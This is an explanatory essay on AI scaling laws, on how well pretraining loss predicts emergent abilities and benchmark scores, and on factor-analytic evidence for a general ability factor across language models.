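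In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) attribute the effect of model size to geometry. A model represents many more features of text than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. The average interference is inversely proportional to the model's width, and they argue that the loss is too. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, which gives an exponent of 1/3, close to the 0.34 and 0.35 of the two Chinchilla fits. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) also derive a scaling law from limited width, but in their model word frequencies matter too.

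These explanations are partly compatible, since one process could limit small models and another could limit models trained on too little text. They have different implications for how to make the loss fall faster. Better text won't change the exponent for parameters if geometry sets it, and a new architecture won't change the exponent for data if the statistics of language set it, provided the architecture learns short contexts quickly enough.

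### Where the curve bends

Researchers have no agreed mechanism to explain the formula, so they have had to find its limits by experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data, with straight lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their runs giving different predictions. The bend suggested that the best models at very large compute budgets might be even smaller than they recommended. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the Chinchilla formula often fits significantly worse than other methods. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. This formula reduced the error of distant extrapolations by 84 percent in one test but only 6 percent in another.

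Some curves change direction altogether. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fit them with several power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend, the formula is:

y = E + K·x^(−p) · (1 + (x/m)^(1/f))^(−qf)

On logarithmic axes, the slope is −p well before the bend at m and −(p + q) well after it, and f sets how gradual the bend is. The formula can describe performance on arithmetic, which may hardly change and then improve sharply. It can also describe double descent, in which the error falls, rises for a while as the model grows, and falls again. Caballero and colleagues found that the formula extrapolated considerably better than earlier ones, though each extra bend adds three constants.

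The same formula shows why a forecaster can miss a bend. Data from well before a bend contain almost no information about where it is or which way the curve will turn. When q = 0.1 and f = 0.5, the last factor differs from 1 by only 0.05 percent at a tenth of the way to the bend, much too little to detect in a noisy training run. At ten times the scale of the bend, it has reduced the excess error by 21 percent.

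A shortage of text changes the curve more predictably. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that further repetition helped less and less, until extra computation brought no gain. If a company runs out of new text, its models' loss will therefore level off sooner than the formula predicts.

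How quickly error falls also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that better text shifts the best balance towards larger models and fewer tokens. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed that careful selection of training examples can make error fall faster than a power law. Measured loss also depends on the test text. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 1.11 on mathematics problems. The same model would average 0.72 on a test with equal amounts of each, and 0.41 on one with nine parts code to one part mathematics. Losses are therefore comparable only on the same text, and losses per token only if the models also divide that text into the same tokens.

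Changes in architecture have usually shifted the curve without changing its slope much. Kaplan and colleagues found that an older network, the LSTM, had a higher loss than the transformer but improved with size at a similar rate over a wide range. With Hoffmann's original constants, a method that cuts the loss above the floor by 29 percent helps about as much as using ten times the computation.

Companies also deliberately depart from the Chinchilla balance of twenty tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run. With the corrected constants, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size trained on four times as much text would have a loss only 0.02 higher, and each answer would cost about a quarter as much. The losses of released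 models may therefore not follow the best possible curve, even if the scaling law is exactly right.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, companies usually measure progress by the pass rate, the share of problems the model solves. It can't exceed 100 percent, so a power law without a ceiling would not make sense.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve instead:

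R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the computation used so far and M is the computation at which the model is halfway to the ceiling. B sets how steep the curve is. With the paper's recommended training method, curves fitted only to the early part of a run closely matched the final result. The paper also found that the method that works best with a little computation can be worse than another with a lot. The table illustrates this with two invented methods that both start at 10 percent and have B = 1. The quick method has a ceiling of 50 percent and M = 1, and the slow one has a ceiling of 70 percent and M = 4.

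| Computation | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22% |
| 10 | 46% | 53% |
| 100 | 50% | 68% |

A forecaster who looked only at the first row would expect the wrong method to win.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the ceiling typically becomes visible only late in training, at budgets most researchers can't afford. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of computation fits as well as a curve with a ceiling, even though the line would eventually predict scores above 100 percent. Both accounted for over 99 percent of the variance on average in the data used to fit them. Extrapolations were highly reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Researchers have tested extrapolations over a much longer range in pretraining.

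*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, learning rate and number of examples per adjustment all followed power laws in the amount of computation. There are still few studies of how reinforcement learning scales, and the curves so far look smooth but less general than those for pretraining. The ceiling on performance also depends on the problems, because a model that has solved nearly all of an easy set has stopped improving on it but may still be improving on harder ones.

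### Computation at answer time

A model can also use more computation after training by reasoning longer or trying a problem many times. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used to answer.

Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had models try the same problems up to thousands of times, and the share solved at least once rose smoothly over four orders of magnitude. On one set of real software problems it went from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained why such curves often follow a power law. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls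 exponentially. But p differs between problems. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure is:

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), for p from 0 to 1

The average follows a power law although no single problem does, as with the learners who practised at different rates. The exponent depends on how many problems the model almost never solves, so the same model can have different exponents on different sets of problems.

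These gains also require a way to recognise a correct answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run tests on a program. Brown and colleagues found that without such a check, the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues found that some models even became less accurate the longer they reasoned about simple counting questions with irrelevant details.

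## Does lower prediction error tell us which abilities will appear?

Engineers can predict a model's pretraining loss quite well before training it, but most people want to know whether it will write working software or prove theorems. Researchers have found links between loss and some abilities, but not others.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, improved only at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing,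 but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted no progress. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might bring more of them.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. An answer to an arithmetic problem usually gets credit only if every digit is right. When they counted how many symbols GPT-3 got wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

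The effect is clearer in a longer task. Suppose a model must get 20 steps right in a row, and each tenfold increase in computation halves its chance of a mistake on any one step.

| Computation | Mistakes per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Tasks completed | Negative log of completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 12 | 0.004% | 10.2 |
| 10 | 20% | 16 | 1.2% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 18 | 12% | 2.1 |
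| 1,000 | 5% | 19 | 36% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 19.5 | 60% | 0.5 |

On a test with 100 such tasks, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would complete about one. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, although accuracy on single steps had been improving all along. The last column falls much more regularly. If we measure its value for the two smallest models and assume that it keeps shrinking by the same factor, we predict completion rates of 14, 43 and 69 percent for the other three, fairly close to their actual rates.

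This explains why some jumps look sudden, but they still matter. The all-or-nothing score is often the one users care about, because a program with one broken line may not run at all. To predict that score, we also have to know how many steps the task takes. The model that makes mistakes on 5 percent of steps would complete 36 percent of 20-step tasks but only 0.6 percent of 100-step tasks. For a task such as finding a new proof, nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take, or even what counts as a step.

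Some jumps remain even with more lenient scoring. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection that scoring causes the jumps, and pointed out that models also improved suddenly on tests where the answer is a single choice, so there are no per-step success rates to multiply. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later work that carefully chosen scores remove only some of the irregularity.

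Some abilities are out of reach for smaller models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. With one layer too few, it fails under any scoring rule. This jump in ability is real, but we can predict it because we know the mechanism and can count the layers. For most abilities that people want to forecast, nobody knows what the equivalent quantity is.

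### Predicting scores in advance

OpenAI made the best-known advance predictions for GPT-4, and described them in its March 2023 technical report. It trained smaller models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a power law with a floor to their loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it accurately predicted the final loss.

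The same report includes a forecast of an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model passes a problem if its program passes the tests. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computation:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a·C^(−k)

C is computation, and a and k are constants. The left-hand side is the same kind of quantity as the last column of the table above, so a smooth fall in it can mean a steep rise in the pass rate. For example, suppose the left-hand side halves with every tenfold increase in computation. If a small model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a model with a thousand times the computation solves it 56 percent of the time.

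OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one whose results it published. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. This was a real success, since OpenAI recorded the forecast before training had finished. But the method extrapolates from the pass rates of small models, so it works only on problems they solve at least occasionally. It gives no forecast for the problems they never solve, which are the ones on which an ability might emerge.

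The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a test in which models had to judge whether someone had been right to take a gamble, given the odds. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones because they judged the decision by how the gamble turned out. A forecaster who extrapolated from those models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it reversed the trend.

Averages over many tests are easier to predict than single tests. In 2024 Samir Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and related the loss L to the average error on 17 tests:

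error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is roughly the error of a model that guesses, and k and γ are constants. The researchers predicted their largest model's average error to within about 3 percent, using models trained with about a twentieth of its computation, but their predictions for individual tests were much less accurate. We would expect this if the misses are partly random. If forecasts for single tests typically miss by 10 points, at random in either direction, the forecast for the average of 17 tests typically misses by only about 2.4. A good forecast of the average can help a company choose a training method, but it doesn't show which abilities the model will have.

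In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto predicted some emergent abilities without training any models. They collected test scores for about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions summarised most of the differences. Within a family of models, such as Meta's Llama, a model's position on these dimensions rose steadily with the logarithm of computation, though some families gained more from the same computation than others. They then used S-curves to relate that position to scores on other tests. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted how stronger ones would do on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from its scores on simpler tests. But fitting each S-curve requires some models whose scores have begun to rise, so the method can't make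 predictions for a task on which every existing model scores zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024, studying five model families on 12 multiple-choice tests. The log-probability a model assigns to the right answer improves fairly predictably with computation, but its score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the likeliest wrong option 0.05, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35, so it answers incorrectly even though it gives the right option three times the probability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step in the calculation from log-probability to final score weakened the correlation with computation. To predict the score, a forecaster must therefore also predict how probability will shift among the wrong answers, which the loss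 does not measure.

In December 2025 Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported that they could forecast test scores better without using the loss. The usual method predicts the loss from computation and then the score from the loss, so any error in the first forecast carries over to the second. If a score rises by 3 points for every 0.01 drop in loss, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss makes the predicted score wrong by 6 points. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from computation, using a power law for the negative logarithm of accuracy much like OpenAI's. They tested it on models with up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and it extrapolated better than the two-step method on several popular tests. The simplest version works only for models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but they also proposed formulas for varying ratios.

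These successes may give too favourable an impression, because researchers tend to choose tests that scale well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing data on how task scores relate to loss. A linear law fitted suitably transformed scores closely in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that on some tasks models get worse with scale, or get worse and then better. It replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that uses information beyond the average loss.

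Some of the other 61 percent of tasks may still be predictable, because they may follow an S-curve, which a straight line fits badly.

Loss is a much better guide when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which pretraining loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, architecture and how text was split into tokens, as long as the models had learned from the same data. Models trained on different data might reach the same average loss with different strengths, such as code for one and medicine for another. Companies usually change their training data between generations, so this finding gives less support to comparing a company's models over several years.

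### Pachocki's scale of abilities

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes such a comparison. He argues that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process: training a model to compress a very large amount of text. Compressing and predicting are equivalent, because an efficient code uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. To compress a computer program well, a model has to predict what the programmer will write next, and this eventually becomes hard to do without working out what the program is for.

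Pachocki links levels of loss to what OpenAI's models could do. The loss is measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. The table converts it into the probability a model typically assigns to the correct token (e^(−loss), a geometric average) and into the compressed size of a million tokens.

| Loss | What Pachocki ties it to | Typical probability of the right token | A million tokens after compression |
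|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 179 kilobytes |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 164 kilobytes |
| 0.76 | Breakthroughs in mathematics | 47% | 137 kilobytes |

He extrapolates the scale to models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would give the right token a probability of about 50 percent. At the 2026 pace, a company would lower its models' loss from 0.76 to 0.69 in less than six months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rates is a partial exception, but it concerned programming problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Nobody in 2022 predicted that breakthroughs in mathematics would come at a loss of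 0.76, and a rise in the typical probability from 40 to 47 percent would have given little reason to expect them. If each generation of models is better than the last and also has a lower loss, almost any list of achievements made afterwards will correlate with falling loss.

The objection does not apply to the weaker claim that models with lower loss are generally more capable. Raschka (2026) observes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss still correlates well with how good the models seem in practice. Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is also a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. But it covers only one company's models on one sample of code. If it proves correct, that would show that Pachocki understood those models well, but not that loss determines abilities.

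A valuable ability may hardly affect the average loss, which is a reason to expect surprises at particular levels of loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some piece of mathematical reasoning, and a model that learns it lowers its loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. Its average loss falls by only 0.0004. The gap of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would equal 200 such changes, and we could not tell from the total which 200 had occurred.

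Mowshowitz notes that in OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also close. GPT-5.2 can do far more than GPT-4, so a loss of about 0.91 can go with very different abilities. Meanwhile, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

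Some of the apparent standstill in loss may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures might not account for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how the company's models divide text into tokens. If the new method cut the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. The loss figures could then hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

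### Why GPT-4o and o3 differ

A measurement problem can explain at most part of the gap between loss and ability. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, released in May 2024, but its capability score was 22 points higher. OpenAI measures this loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so finished models built on equally good base models, or even on the same one, can have very different abilities. Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning would not help much, because a model that has learned to give good answers often becomes worse at predicting ordinary text.

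Raschka distinguishes three stages. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, and post-training lets it access that knowledge. The harness, the software that connects the model to tools and files, lets it apply that knowledge. Suppose a base model has all the knowledge it needs to solve a math problem but finds the solution in only 1 attempt out of 50. Reinforcement learning rewards the successful attempts, so the model uses the approach that worked more often. It may then solve the problem half the time without having learned any new mathematics.

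OpenAI also trained o3 to reason at length before it answers, which gives it a chance to notice its mistakes. In the 20-step task above, a model that makes a mistake on 10 percent of steps succeeds 12 percent of the time. If it learns to find and correct three quarters of its mistakes, only 2.5 percent of steps stay wrong and it succeeds 60 percent of the time. In the table, the same gain took a hundred times as much training computation. The model's first guess at each step has not improved, so a measure of how well it predicts the next token would not show the improvement.

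Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a similar explanation as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note of December 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they suggest that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss changes little. Anthropic's experience is consistent with the hypothesis, since Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss.

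The best estimate of how much of models' improvement is not reflected in their loss comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. After adjusting the losses for differences in tokens, Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Loss and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variance in scores. Models with lower loss scored higher than others released at about the same time, but scores also rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the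 same period, so about half of that pace did not depend on lower loss.

Ivanov also addressed the complaint that OpenAI's curve is based on code, which makes up more of the training data for newer models. Losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other text correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly changed the result. This suggests that code is a reasonable measure, at least for these models, but 19 models from a year and a half are a small sample. Release date also reflects everything that improved over time, including post-training and the amount of reasoning per answer.

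OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in 11 months, which would have taken more than three years at Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year. Ivanov studied only reasoning models, so that rate leaves out the jump from the switch to reasoning. A forecaster in 2024 with a perfect curve for pretraining loss, and a perfect conversion from loss to scores for the models of that time, would have missed this jump.

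A high loss doesn't guarantee that a model is weak either. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A company that had promised to stay above some level of loss could look for subtler ways to raise its model's loss without making the model less capable. Even if no company did this, Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming that the open-weight results carry over to the leading companies. They may not, since a company that could no longer lower its loss would have a strong incentive to put more effort into post-training.

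## Do AI models have a general factor of ability?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ivanov compared with loss, describes each model with one number. This works only if models that do better on one benchmark also tend to do better on others. People's scores on mental tests follow this pattern, called the positive manifold, and several groups have looked for it in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

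### One factor or several

Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tested 83 models across six creative domains, reports one factor that accounts for 82 percent of the variance and persists after controlling for a measure of reasoning.

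Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. Human abilities are less uniform. Among older Europeans, scores on one kind of word recall predicted scores on another kind much better than they predicted arithmetic scores.

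An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one, which it labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was still 0.56, and the factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. One reason the study found more than one factor is that its sample included both base models and models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, which here meant predicting the next token. A study can find this split only if it includes both kinds of model and tests both skills. The three-factor statistical model also fitted the data poorly, so the number of factors is uncertain.

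| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance, largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies used different methods. For example, the first principal component of 12 tests that correlate at 0.73 on average would account for about 75 percent of the variance, whereas Ilić and Gignac's factor accounted for 66 percent.

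### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 to see whether the factor changed over time. Only 19 of them had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), writing short programs (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

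Some of this is progress, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance on each benchmark. If date explains 60 percent of the variance on two benchmarks, they will correlate at 0.60 even if nothing else connects them, and five such benchmarks will have a first component of 68 percent. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77 percent, but all ten correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71, so models that did well for their date on one benchmark usually did well for their date on the others.

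Krakauer then analysed each era separately, using the four benchmarks with the most data.

| Era | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the factor was strongest when every company was building larger models in the same way, and it weakened once some models specialised in long reasoning or tool use. But the 64 percent figure is based on four models. Four models with random scores on four unrelated benchmarks would still produce a first component that accounts for about 60 percent of the variance on average, because with so few models some benchmarks correlate by chance. Krakauer accepts that the last era has too little data for a significance test.

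The evidence for a smaller decline is stronger. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent between the second and third eras in the table, with seven models in each. Both figures are well above chance, and neither era had a significant second factor. However, the average score also rose, from 59 to 80 percent. As scores approach a ceiling, the real differences between models shrink and random error accounts for more of the remaining variation. This lowers the correlations even if the models have not specialised, and 14 models are too few to tell whether specialisation or the ceiling caused the decline.

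Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores of all 19 models. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of hidden trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding. But the subtraction itself produces most of the negative average. It leaves roughly the difference between each of a model's scores and that model's own average. These differences must add up to about zero, so if one is positive, others must be negative. With five benchmarks, their correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programs (0.53).

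### What makes the scores rise together?

Model size, like release date, can raise many scores at once. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found an average rank correlation of 0.64 across 19 varied reasoning tasks, but only 0.48 after subtracting the score expected from each model's number of parameters. Kearns argues that the dominant factor, which explained 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance, is partly a proxy for size. When the statistical model took size into account, two factors with 41 and 36 percent replaced it. Yet almost the same split appeared when Kearns left size out and allowed only for scores flattening near the top and bottom of the scale. The choice of curve therefore affects the number of factors at least as much as size does.

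If larger models are better at nearly everything, size is a cause of general ability, not an alternative explanation for it. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count correlated with general ability at 0.54, so it accounts for about 29 percent of the variance. Brain volume accounts for 6 percent of the variance in people's IQ. We therefore know more about why models differ in general ability than about why people do. But the factor may then measure how many resources each model received, and it need not correspond to a single mechanism inside the model. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states that a factor loading "records association in a fitted model, not an internal mechanism."

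Many of the models are also related. Most of the thousands of models on one public leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*). Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies partly by comparing names, which cannot detect a shared base model, so their 591 models amount to far fewer than 591 independent observations. Comparisons of brain size have the same problem with the great apes, which are closely related.

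Companies also train their models on much the same web text. A model that has learned from more of this text has covered more law, medicine and history, so its scores in all three may rise together even if learning one subject doesn't help with the others. Thomson explained the correlations between human tests in a similar way.

A strong general factor can also appear when developers target benchmarks. A company with twice the budget can buy twice as many training problems in coding, chemistry and accounting, and improve its model at each separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls a world that works like this "contingent". A "deep" world also produces a strong general factor, but there a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that raises it improves its model at everything.

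In Epoch AI's data, which cover a more varied set of benchmarks than Krakauer's, the general factor (the first component) accounted for only about half the variance. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if they are good at operating a computer or carrying out office work over many steps, but relatively weak at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

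Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. If that had raised one deep ability, Claude should have become just as exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it did not. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak because a deep ability could coexist with some specialised training. Whether the world is contingent matters for forecasting because, if it is, broad progress will last only as long as developers keep paying for improvement in each area.

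### Abilities that every model has or lacks

The general factor also depends on which tests researchers choose. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, and their three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. They expected to find four broad abilities beneath the general factor, as there are in people, but that statistical model failed, and only a combined factor for reading and knowledge appeared. None of the tests required spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such a narrow set of tests may have inflated the general factor, though they point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

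A wider battery of tests would not fully solve the problem. The ADeLe Team, which published a set of ability scales for AI in *Nature* in 2026, points out that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all the models have or all lack, because it works only on differences between models. The table shows invented scores for three models and a person.

| | Language | Mathematics | Spatial puzzles |
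|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Model B | 75% | 55% | 10% |
| Model C | 90% | 70% | 15% |
| Person | 70% | 45% | 95% |

Among the models, every correlation is 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance. But even the best model fails most of the spatial puzzles. Adding the person to the sample lowers the correlation between language and spatial puzzles from 1 to about −0.1.

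The table shows that a single factor is compatible with uneven abilities, because the factor describes differences between models, whereas unevenness is a difference between tasks. The ADeLe Team, however, calls it inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are uneven. Real models look somewhat like the invented ones in the table. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems and finds profiles with similar shapes but different overall levels. Factual knowledge and language are among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight are among the weakest.

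Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with people directly. In Raven's matrices, where the test-taker works out the missing figure in a pattern, people solved about 81 percent of the puzzles as images but only about 44 percent of a text version that used symbols. Models generally did better on the text version. Another test involved searching boxes for hidden tokens. People's main difficulty was remembering where they had looked, while models had access to the full history of the search but still made mistakes in using it.

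Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices were almost uncorrelated with that average, at 0.09, even though psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the best measures of g in people. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher or lower.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index treats groups of people as additional test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and about as well as chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single score can rank both groups correctly. The extension instead uses four scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering benchmarks. By August 2026, models were ahead of every human group, including committees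 of experts, on scientific knowledge, but experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. These rankings are uncertain because only 6 percent of the possible scores were available. The researchers had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and even then four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

### Scales defined in advance

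The ADeLe Team instead chooses the abilities before looking at any scores. It defines 18, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge, with written criteria for how much of each a question requires. A problem about reaction rates might require a lot of chemistry, a moderate amount of arithmetic and little social understanding. A model's profile shows how its success rate falls as questions require more of each ability. Because the criteria describe the questions, adding new models to the sample does not change the scales.

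This also allows a check of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability its designers intended. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their questions demanded. It scored each benchmark by dividing the number of abilities both claimed and measured by the number either claimed or measured. The highest score was 40 percent, for a set of university science problems. Nine benchmarks scored zero, including question sets from the SAT and LSAT, two American admissions tests. If most benchmarks mix abilities in this way, some of the correlation between them comes from overlap in what their questions demand. A mathematics benchmark with long, wordy problems will correlate with a reading benchmark even if mathematics and reading are separate abilities.

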